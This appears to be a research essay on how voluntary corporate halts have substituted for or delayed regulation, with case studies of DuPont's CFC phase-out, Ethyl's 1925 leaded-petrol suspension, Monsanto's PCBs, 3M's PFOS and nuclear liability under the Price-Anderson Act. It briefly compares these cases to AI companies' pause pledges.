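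DuPont called for regulation while it was still selling CFCs, and this call probably did more for the treaty than its later decision to stop. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the call as the critical moment in the controversy. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont with breaking up industry's united front against international limits. The American government already wanted strong controls, and the main opposition came from the European Community, which relied heavily on its own chemical companies. Benedick recalls that his team came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. When some American officials tried to weaken the American position in 1987, American industry did not join them.

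The treaty committed its members to cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998. DuPont endorsed it, although the company had publicly argued only for a limit on production, with no immediate cut.

### Refusal and reversal in March 1988

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger asked DuPont to honour its pledge from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March, repeating the pledge but writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

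Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, published its review of past measurements. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. Existing models had predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at current emissions. McFarland, the only panel member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont end almost all CFC production. Management agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

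The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply. These sales made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue. DuPont initially gave no date for ending production, but it later aimed to stop making the two most common types by 2000.

In 1988 DuPont promised to voluntarily stop making CFCs, but it was still making them more than seven years later. Merck, by contrast, took Vioxx off the market within a week of learning the trial results. DuPont planned to stop by the end of 1994, a year before American rules would require it. But 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and carmakers feared a shortage. The government asked DuPont to continue for another year, and it did.

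### What the announcement could have changed

The treaty's members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. The 2000 phase-out is the binding rule that DuPont's announcement most likely influenced, if it influenced any.

Falkner makes the best case that DuPont's announcement influenced regulation. In 1987 producers and users had said that a complete phase-out was neither technically nor economically feasible, and governments had few other sources of advice on the question. Once DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed a phase-out, that objection was much harder to sustain. DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most of the industries that used CFCs continued to do. The head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes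 could be available soon. In September 1988 Thomas himself called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major change in policy.

By August, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, two of the other four American producers, had also said they would leave the business (The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*). Germany's Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December, and the German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to go faster. In March 1989 the Community decided to end CFC production by 2000. A day later, President Bush set the same goal for the United States, provided that safe substitutes were available.

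But everyone on this list had also seen the Ozone Trends Panel's report, which came out nine days before DuPont's announcement. Benedick credits the scientific findings for the tightening of the treaty. Even before the report, in November 1987, American lawmakers were calling for a stronger treaty, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute. Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, note that there were early signs of global depletion during the negotiations, but that the negotiators did not take them into account. The negotiators would probably have had to reopen the treaty once the panel confirmed those signs.

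Rival companies had their own reasons to phase out CFCs. A manager at ICI said it had been "quite clear" that these CFCs would eventually disappear. CFCs made up only 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, and the company changed its position after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut. Electronics companies, which had seemed the hardest users to convert, found other ways to clean circuit boards without waiting for DuPont. World consumption of the CFC they used fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

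By 1990 DuPont was no longer ahead of the regulators. The European Community wanted to end CFC production by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. Falkner attributes much of this difference to the companies, since Hoechst was ready for an early date and DuPont doubted it could meet one. In January 1990 DuPont testified that a July 1996 deadline would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (Cry Wolf Project). In October 1991 the company chose 1996 as its own end date, after new findings that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

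The announcement most likely helped persuade the American government to support a phase-out some months sooner and made it easier to agree on 2000 as the deadline. Even without it, the London meeting would very likely have tightened the 50% limit.

The treaty may also have influenced DuPont's decision more than the other way around. Before 1987, a company that gave up CFCs alone could expect to lose customers to its competitors, as American producers had after the aerosol ban. DuPont had supported the Montreal Protocol only once American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. By March 1988, it could promise to leave the market knowing that its main rivals would have to cut production too.

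### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it had followed the science. The timing in 1988 supports this, because the company refused to act on 4 March and reversed itself within days of the panel's report. Heckert said that DuPont had waited for hard evidence and then acted without hesitation. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

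That may be literally true, but managers had been considering those effects for two years. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the real decision came in 1986, when DuPont began moving towards substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement only sped this up. In 1986 DuPont still described the scientific uncertainties as large, so the scientific evidence alone explains the 1988 change better than the 1986 one. Even in 1988, the science was not managers' only consideration. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs warned his colleagues that another producer would announce its withdrawal if they did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

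Critics have usually attributed DuPont's turn against CFCs to the money it could make from substitutes. A popular version of this theory is that the company turned against them when its patents ran out, as Syngenta and other pesticide companies did with their older products. But Smith dates the expiry of the patents to the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

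The better version of the argument that DuPont had a commercial motive for supporting regulation concerns prices. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, so it could take in the same revenue from a fifth of the volume or less. The substitutes were also harder to make, so only a few large companies could compete. But nobody would pay such prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. This resembles a strategy of raising rivals' costs, since the small producers that could not make substitutes stood to lose most.

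If DuPont had been planning since 1986 to capture a new market, as this explanation holds, one would expect it to have invested more in substitutes. According to Smith, the company's spending on research into substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half its usual rate until 1988. European producers suspected a secret technical breakthrough, but DuPont said publicly in 1986 that substitutes were still five years away. The eventual profits were also less certain than the price estimates suggest. Congress put a special tax on CFCs in 1990 and limited some of the substitutes, and many customers switched to methods that needed neither CFCs nor substitutes. Falkner concludes that the treaty was a second-best outcome for the producers, who had fought regulation for more than a decade.

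Fear of American law is probably the best explanation for the change in 1986. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the EPA could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. That is a much easier test than the one OSHA has to meet for workplace rules. The EPA found in 1980 that CFCs posed such a danger but then did nothing, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The settlement required the agency to make a decision on CFC production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first.

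DuPont had already seen from the aerosol ban how a purely American rule could hurt its market share. If rules were coming anyway, it had reason to prefer a treaty that also covered ICI and Atochem. The hope of profit made such a treaty easier to accept, but without the threat of domestic regulation, DuPont might well have kept asking for more research.

There is much less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Plastics companies had worried in writing about unlimited liability for vinyl chloride, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, report nothing similar about CFCs. A patient with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that CFCs had caused it, and even more to prove that DuPont had made those CFCs.

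### Who decided that the evidence was good enough

DuPont's pledge did not define "reputable evidence" or name anyone to judge it, so in practice the company decided for itself. An ordinary reader of the advertisements could have accepted either the National Academy's 1976 report or the EPA's 1980 finding as sufficient, but DuPont did not. As late as 1986, it pointed out that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone.

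Measured ozone loss was a poor test for when to stop making CFCs, because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, and some for more than a century. By the time anyone can measure the loss, the CFCs that will cause further losses are already in the air, so a company that waits for the measurement stops too late to prevent them.

DuPont had some excuse for waiting. The predicted ozone loss fell from 16% to as little as 2% within a few years, and a company that had closed its plants because of the earlier figure would have looked rash in 1983. An outside judge and a threshold fixed in advance would have handled the changing estimates better than either acting hastily or waiting indefinitely. Smith proposes that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof and promised to stop when the evidence met them. AI companies that promise to pause under certain conditions face the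 same problem if they alone decide when those conditions are met.

Smith also argues that the pledge helped DuPont keep selling CFCs by making the company look responsible and slowing the move towards a ban. If so, the pledge was an early case of substitution, although it did not prevent the aerosol ban. DuPont gave up nothing by making the pledge in 1975, when it expected research to clear its product or at least to take years.

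The pledge later allowed the three senators to hold DuPont to its own words, and their letter embarrassed a company that was proud of its environmental record. DuPont denied that the letter had affected its decision, but when its officials visited several senators on 24 March to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The senators' request had failed by itself three weeks earlier. But in refusing it, Heckert had renewed the pledge in writing, and after the panel's report he could hardly claim that the evidence was still missing.

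Chlorine built up over Antarctica during the wait. Its natural level there was 0.6 parts per billion, and the ozone hole developed once it passed about 2, apparently around 1979. By the late 1980s, it had reached 3 and was still rising. For the ozone over Antarctica to recover, chlorine would have to fall back to 2, which takes decades. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times in 1988 expected each 1% loss of ozone to cause 5% to 7% more skin cancer. At that rate, a lasting loss of 3% would mean roughly 15% to 21% more.

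DuPont was responsible for only part of that. It had about 27% of the world market in 1985, when producers made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs, so its share was about 600 million pounds a year. If DuPont alone had stopped in 1980, competitors with idle plants would have replaced much of its output.

DuPont probably contributed more to the delay through its research decisions. In 1980 it published a list of compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses, though it still had to complete toxicity tests and build factories. It then shelved the work for lack of a market. DuPont later estimated that substitutes needed about five years of development once the incentives existed. If it had backed the EPA's proposal in 1980 instead of organising against it, some of those substitutes might have been on sale by the time the British scientists reported the ozone hole.

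## Voluntary halts that took the place of regulation

On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation stopped selling leaded petrol throughout the United States, at real expense, although no national law or order required it to. Sales resumed in 1926 after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and no federal agency proposed to limit the lead for health reasons until 1972. DuPont, which had helped to set up Ethyl, later promised to stop selling CFCs, and that promise helped it to keep selling them for years.

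### Doing just enough to avoid a law

A company might give something up voluntarily to avoid having to give up more. The economics paper *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this choice. Getting a law passed takes the public considerable effort and money, because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. In the model, companies can restrain themselves before the public decides whether a campaign is worth the trouble.

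Suppose a factory's neighbours value each tonne of pollution it cuts at 10, and that a campaign would cost them 30 and win a law requiring a cut of 8 tonnes. If the factory does nothing, they will campaign, because the law is worth 80 to them. But if the factory has already cut 5 tonnes, the law would add only 3 more. Those are worth 30, the same as the cost of the campaign, so the neighbours gain nothing by campaigning. The factory avoids the law by cutting 5 tonnes instead of 8.

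The neighbours end up with 50 in either case, because a law worth 80 would have cost them 30 to win. The air is dirtier than under the law, but nobody is worse off. The factory has to cut more when its neighbours can organise more easily. It has to cut 7 tonnes if a campaign costs only 10, but can carry on as before if a campaign costs 80 or more.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at actual releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases as the threat grew. That fits the model, but more conservationists may also mean more customers and employees who object to pollution, and a company might respond to them without thinking about regulation.

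The result that nobody loses depends on the neighbours knowing how harmful the pollution is. Suppose each tonne does 10 worth of harm, but only the factory knows this and the neighbours estimate 4. They expect a law to bring them 32, barely more than the campaign costs, so the factory can stop the campaign by cutting half a tonne. The neighbours gain 5 from that cut, whereas a law would have left them with 50 after the cost of the campaign. A company that knows much more than the public about its product can therefore avoid regulation by making a very small concession.

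Voluntary action can also postpone a rule without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulation, boycotts and corporate self-restraint over time, and finds that the possibility of self-restraint saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay matters much more with a substance that stays in soil, water or people's bodies than with a product whose harm stops when the company acts.

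Experiments suggest that voluntary action by companies reduces the demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This suggests that one company halting alone would reduce the demand for a law less than an industry-wide promise such as the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. But an experiment can only measure what people want when they read about a programme, and a legislator may want something different after a disaster.

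### The deaths at Bayway

In the early 1920s, car makers wanted more powerful engines, but ordinary petrol tended to ignite unevenly in them, making them knock and lose power. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knocking. According to Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, a penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont were soon partners in Ethyl, the company that marketed it.

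Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, answered that the company had considered it very seriously, though "no actual experimental data has been taken".

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to do the experiments. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses the Bureau's correspondence to show that the contracts became steadily more restrictive. The first, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts for comment, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. The Bureau even stopped using the word "lead" in its internal letters, because a superintendent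 feared how newspapers would use it.

In late October 1924, workers making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and become violent. Five of them died within a week, and 35 of the other 44 fell seriously ill. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. The Deepwater workers called their plant the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Rosner and Markowitz put the deaths at the three sites at eleven or more, while Kovarik counts nineteen.

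Midgley told the press that the men had been careless, and washed his hands in the additive to show that it was safe. He had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found in experiments that exhaust fumes posed little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading experts on lead, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up.

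State and local officials acted before better experiments were done. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. The deaths had therefore led to binding rules, though only local ones, six months before Ethyl stopped sales.

### Ethyl's halt and the Surgeon General's committee

At the end of April 1925, the Surgeon General called a conference on the additive for 20 May. Rosner and Markowitz write that Ethyl suspended sales at the end of that conference, but the committee that later examined the fuel dated the suspension to 5 May. By then drivers had used around 300 million gallons of the fuel.

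Ethyl halted sales voluntarily and without a public warning. Its directors cited scientists' disagreement about the additive's effects and an upcoming conference on the evidence. They did not say the product was dangerous, and Ethyl intended to resume sales if the experts allowed it. The halt covered the whole industry because no other company was selling the additive. Competitors sold other anti-knock fuels, but none could take Ethyl's customers by selling leaded petrol.

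More than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health attended the conference in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, replied that it was no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned.

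The main disagreement was over the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had written to the Bureau of Mines that nobody should introduce such a substance for general use until it was "proved harmless". Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, thought a health commissioner could not forbid the fuel without evidence that it had hurt the public, and he saw none in the large cities' statistics. Most of the public health experts agreed with him.

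Hamilton doubted that anyone could make leaded petrol safe. A factory owner might control lead within a factory, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She also urged the companies to find another additive. Howard and his colleagues maintained that there was no practical alternative. Kovarik shows this was untrue, because Midgley's own papers discussed alcohol and benzol, which other companies were already selling in fuel blends. The conference had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but decided at the last minute that alternatives were outside its scope and finished in a day.

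Even so, opponents of leaded petrol thought they had won. Ethyl had stopped selling, and the Surgeon General was to appoint a committee of university scientists to study the question. Hamilton called the conference great progress since the days when she had to plead with munitions factory managers for basic precautions.

The committee compared men in Dayton and Cincinnati who worked with leaded petrol with men who did not. J. P. Leake, Lawrence Kolb and others carried out the investigation, which appeared in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). They examined 252 men:

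| Group | Men |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but the investigators found no obvious signs of lead poisoning in those who worked with leaded petrol. In January 1926, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee suggested that the Surgeon General write these regulations and the states enforce them.

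By September 1926, signs at Standard Oil's filling stations announced that Ethyl was back. In *Ethyl Gas*, an article for the communist Daily Worker, Sparks (1926) sarcastically told readers they could feel relieved unless they worked in a garage or a plant that made the additive.

### What the study could not have detected

The investigators were looking for the kind of lead poisoning that doctors already knew from factories, and they studied too few men to reliably detect even that. If leaded petrol had visibly poisoned one in every hundred people who worked with it, their study of 134 exposed drivers and garage workers would still have had about a one in four chance of finding no cases (0.99^134 ≈ 0.26).

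The drivers had used leaded petrol for two years at most. Lead accumulates slowly in the body, and the committee warned that longer experience might show "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* adds that no blood test for lead was available yet, and that investigators did not recognise the damaged red cells as a warning sign.

The subjects were all working men, so the study could not show how lead affects children, who are the most vulnerable to it. No one measured the subjects' intelligence or behaviour either. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, lists loss of IQ and shortened attention span among the main effects on children, and heart disease, stroke and early death among the main effects on adults.

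The comparison between drivers would also have missed much of the danger to the public. The men who drove on unleaded petrol worked for the city of Dayton, where other cars used leaded petrol, so both groups breathed the same street air. If that air had harmed everyone in the city equally, the two groups would have looked alike and leaded petrol would have seemed harmless.

To estimate exposure in the streets, the committee relied largely on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory. The laboratory could not find 70% of the lead in the exhaust and concluded that it had stayed in the engine. This is doubtful, because by a rough calculation, a car that burned 500 gallons a year, with 3 grams of the additive in each gallon, would have collected more than half a kilogram of lead in its engine every year. Independent scientists finally measured the air in the 1960s and found far more lead than the committee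 had estimated.

The committee knew its study was limited. It wrote that conditions might become "very different from those studied by us" if use of the fuel spread, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, wanted the report to state that the time allowed had made a more extensive study impossible. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

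### Forty-six years without a federal limit

The government did not follow up the study. Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, argued that the industry, rather than the public, should pay for the research, and he then dominated the subject for forty years. He taught that some lead in the body was natural and that lead did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children.

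In January 1959, the Public Health Service convened a committee to consider raising the maximum amount of additive in leaded petrol from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. Americans had been burning leaded petrol for more than thirty years, but the committee still prepared by reading the proceedings of the 1925 conference and the 1926 study, which covered 252 men and lasted seven months, along with more recent papers.

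Independent evidence eventually came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been trying to work out the age of the Earth. He found so much lead in his laboratory, clothes and hair that he had to invent new methods to keep it out of his samples. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural level of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication because he thought it was so wrong that people should demolish it in public. The two men testified to the Senate the following summer. Later work on polar ice and ocean sediments supported Patterson.

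The EPA, founded in 1970, proposed a limit on 23 February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. The agency could go ahead because it read the new Clean Air Act as allowing action without irrefutable evidence of harm, which was close to what Henderson had asked for in 1925. The EPA relied on effects that appeared above about 40 micrograms, half of Kehoe's threshold for adults. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976. The EPA then tightened the limit in stages, and the last leaded petrol for ordinary cars went off sale at the end of 1995.

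Hardly anyone involved remembered the debate over leaded petrol in the 1920s. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the lawsuit knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called the ban the first law of its kind, although the newspaper had covered New York's ban sixty years earlier.

It is hard to say how much of the delay Ethyl's halt caused. A national ban was unlikely in 1925 anyway, because the Public Health Service could study a fuel and advise on it but had no power to forbid it, and few in Congress wanted to restrain the car industry. But more states and cities might have passed bans if Ethyl had kept selling while newspapers were still reporting deaths. The halt gave them a reason to wait for the committee. It probably replaced some local rules, though not all, since New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

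The halt also put pressure on the committee to hurry. Ethyl was losing money every month it sold nothing, and the committee had instructions to decide early. It had to say whether there were good grounds for a ban, and after seven months it had found none. Nobody had yet proved harm, and in practice that finding allowed Ethyl to sell for decades. If Ethyl had promised to stay off the market until a long study was complete, its halt might have been much more useful, but few companies could afford to wait that long.

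### PCBs

Monsanto was almost the only American maker of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids that resist heat and do not conduct electricity. Manufacturers used them to insulate transformers and capacitors, and put them in paints, adhesives and carbonless copying paper. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in fish and birds. Other scientists soon found them across the world, and in 1968 more than a thousand people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil that contained them.

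Between 1970 and 1972, Monsanto stopped selling PCBs for uses from which they could easily escape, and supplied them only for sealed electrical equipment. It also required the remaining customers to accept legal liability for any harm, so managers were clearly concerned about lawsuits as well as wildlife. A federal task force reviewed PCBs in 1972 and broadly endorsed the same division between open and closed uses. For the next four years, Monsanto's policy largely took the place of a federal rule.

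The policy had a serious gap, because PCBs also escaped from the factories that put them into sealed equipment. By 1975, New York officials knew that two General Electric capacitor plants had badly contaminated the Hudson River, and in 1976 the state closed most commercial fishing there. Congress was then in its fifth year of debating the Toxic Substances Control Act. Senator Gaylord Nelson proposed an amendment to ban PCBs, and the Act that became law in October 1976 specifically prohibited most uses of them outside sealed equipment from 1978 and all manufacture from 1979, with some exemptions.

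Monsanto ended PCB production in 1977, before the manufacturing ban took effect, so the ban stopped little American production. But it prevented anyone else from starting and gave the EPA authority over equipment still in use.

### PFOS and PFOA

3M used perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) and related chemicals in its Scotchgard stain repellent, in food packaging and in firefighting foam. These chemicals hardly break down, and in the late 1990s 3M found PFOS in the blood of donors across the country who had never worked with it. On 16 May 2000, the company announced that it would stop making the chemicals, which brought in about $320 million a year. That was 2% of its sales, about the same share as CFCs had contributed at DuPont.

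Like Ethyl, 3M did not issue a public warning. It insisted in its statement that the products were safe and presented the exit as responsible management of chemicals that persist in the environment. Over the next few days, EPA officials gave a more worrying account and made clear that they had been pressing 3M and had been prepared to act if it did not. The exit was voluntary only in the sense that 3M acted before it was ordered to.

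In 2002 the EPA issued two rules covering 88 chemicals of this kind. Companies had to notify the agency at least 90 days before making or importing one of them for a new use, so that it could review the plan and perhaps stop it. The rules exempted a few continuing uses, such as semiconductor manufacturing. They made it difficult for an American rival to take over 3M's PFOS business, but did not require anyone to remove PFOS from drinking water and did not cover the closely related PFOA.

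DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M since the 1950s and needed it to make Teflon. When 3M stopped supplying it, DuPont began producing its own in North Carolina in 2002. It was unusual for a customer, rather than a competitor, to fill the gap. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, partly in environmental projects, to settle the EPA's charges that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. The agency still did not ban the chemical. In 2006 it invited DuPont and seven other companies to eliminate PFOA voluntarily by 2015, and they accepted.

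These voluntary steps reduced people's exposure. Between 1999 and 2018, the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85%, and that of PFOA by about 70%. A rule issued in 2000 might not have done much more for people exposed through household products, but it could have done far more for towns with contaminated wells, because water companies had no federal duty to test for the chemicals regularly or to filter them out.

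The EPA set the first national drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS in April 2024, almost 24 years after 3M announced that it would stop making them. It allowed 4 parts per trillion of each and gave water systems until 2029 to comply. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep these two limits but extend the deadline to 2031, which required a new rule. It also said it intended to rescind the limits it had set on several related chemicals.

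### Why PCBs were different

Monsanto controlled nearly all American production of PCBs, just as Ethyl controlled the supply of leaded petrol. Malhotra and colleagues' finding suggests that both halts should have weakened demand for a law, and Monsanto's probably did for a few years. The two cases differed because Monsanto's customers continued to pollute a famous river while Congress was already writing a chemicals law. Nelson only had to add a section to a bill that was likely to pass.

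Independent scientists could also measure PCBs. Jensen did not work for Monsanto, and after he published his results, other laboratories could look for the same chemicals in their own samples of fish and birds. Ethyl, by contrast, paid for most of the research on its product until the 1960s, so the public was like the neighbours who underestimate the harm of each tonne of pollution.

Resistance to the PCB ban was probably weaker, too. By 1976 makers of paint and copying paper had managed without PCBs for several years, and Monsanto was preparing to leave the business. Ethyl, by contrast, expected to go on selling leaded petrol and fought the EPA in court. 3M had given up PFOS, but DuPont and others still depended on PFOA, so they had strong reason to resist a rule that covered the whole family of chemicals.

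The most important difference between PCBs and PFOS was legal. Congress itself banned PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act, so the EPA never had to show that the benefits of a ban outweighed its costs. For other chemicals already on the market, the Act required the agency to show this and defend it in court. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, which had taken ten years to prepare, because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome remedy. The EPA therefore had little hope of banning PFOS in 2000, when the evidence of harm to people was much thinner than it was for asbestos. It could far more easily issue a rule on new uses.

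Congress might have banned PFOS by name, as it did PCBs, if people outside 3M had known about it in time. In 1975, while Congress was still debating the Act, two university scientists found an unidentified fluorine compound in human blood and asked 3M whether its products could be the source. 3M did not help them identify it, so Congress had no reason to consider PFOS when deciding which chemicals to ban.

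## Nuclear power and the choice to insure the risk

A government can also believe that a product is dangerous and still help companies keep making it. In the 1950s, reactor builders told Congress that one accident could ruin them. Congress agreed, and in 1957 it limited their liability for an accident and promised federal money for the victims.

### The companies' condition

Until 1954 the federal government owned every American reactor and would have paid for any accident. When Congress considered letting private companies build reactors, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, warned that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer was worth. He wanted private insurers to cover as much as they could and the government to cover the rest. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, follows the dispute from McCune's warning onward.

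Congress opened the industry that year without settling liability, and executives raised the issue again in 1955. Representative Chet Holifield of California, who wanted the government to build reactors itself, said companies had campaigned hard to enter the business and were now "putting their big toe in the water" and complaining that it was cold.

Some companies were in less of a hurry than General Electric. In 1955 Westinghouse told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that it was willing to wait while insurers studied the problem. Consolidated Edison's president testified the same year that a lack of insurance would not hold up his company's reactor. In March 1956 he said the company would build the reactor but would not put fuel in it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Members of Congress had introduced the first two liability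 bills earlier that month, so his statement may have been partly a bargaining position.

McCune made the clearest threat on 26 March 1957. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois unless Congress passed a liability law that session. He said all the company's civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to halt work if it could not get protection.

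Those clauses made the threat more believable, because General Electric could leave without breaking its contracts. But when an earlier version of the bill failed in 1956, industry representatives privately assured AEC chairman Lewis Strauss that the delay would not hold up their reactors. Most of them probably expected the bill to pass the following year, and nobody can say how many would have left if Congress had refused for good.

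The companies called a serious accident extremely improbable, but a company can believe that and still refuse the risk. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 1 in 100,000 each year, a reactor that runs for thirty years has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of destroying the company. Directors might reasonably reject those odds for a business that brought in a small part of their profits. Congress could learn from their refusal how bad they thought an accident could be, but very little about how likely it was.

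### What an accident might do

The committee first heard damage estimates in May 1956 from Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner. His highest estimate for property damage was $200 million. A month later, the AEC explained that Libby had measured reactors by the heat they produced, which was about four times their electrical output. For a station as large as Dresden, the corrected estimate of damage from a complete release of radioactive material was between $180 million and $900 million.

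The committee asked for a fuller study, and the AEC assigned it to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The resulting AEC report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, reached Congress in March 1957 and became known by its document number, WASH-740. Its hypothetical reactor was about 30 miles from a major city and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly all the radioactive material it would ever hold.

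The study projected no injuries among the public if the containment building held. If half the radioactive material escaped, it estimated 0 to 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries, and property damage of $500,000 to about $7 billion, depending heavily on the weather.

Some experts refused to estimate the probability of such a release. Others guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. The study used the most pessimistic figure, though it described these numbers as having "no demonstrable basis in fact". Assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, this gives an average of three deaths a year in a country of about 170 million people. An American's yearly risk of dying in a reactor accident would be roughly 1 in 50 million, compared with 1 in 5,000 for a car accident.

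Strauss told the committee that the study showed both how unlikely a catastrophe was and why Congress should pass the indemnity bill soon. Holifield cited the same study when he voted against the bill.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress had other options. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore had proposed that the government build several types of reactor itself. The Senate passed their bill by 49 votes to 40 in July 1956, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191. Holifield also wanted reactors kept on isolated government sites until engineers had more experience with them. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover a reactor, Congress should not gamble with the lives of people in nearby cities.

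The AEC wanted to indemnify companies without limit because it saw no sound basis for choosing one. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought Congress would never approve unlimited indemnity. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested a limit of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The committee kept that limit after the AEC's correction in 1956 and again after WASH-740.

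President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. It required the owner of a large power reactor to carry $60 million of private insurance, about as much as insurers would sell and four times the most they had offered any other industry. The government would pay up to $500 million more. The Act set that total, $560 million, as the limit on what everyone who designed, built, supplied or ran the reactor could together owe the public. In the costliest accident that WASH-740 considered, that sum would have covered 8% of the property damage, and the victims would have had to ask Congress for the rest.

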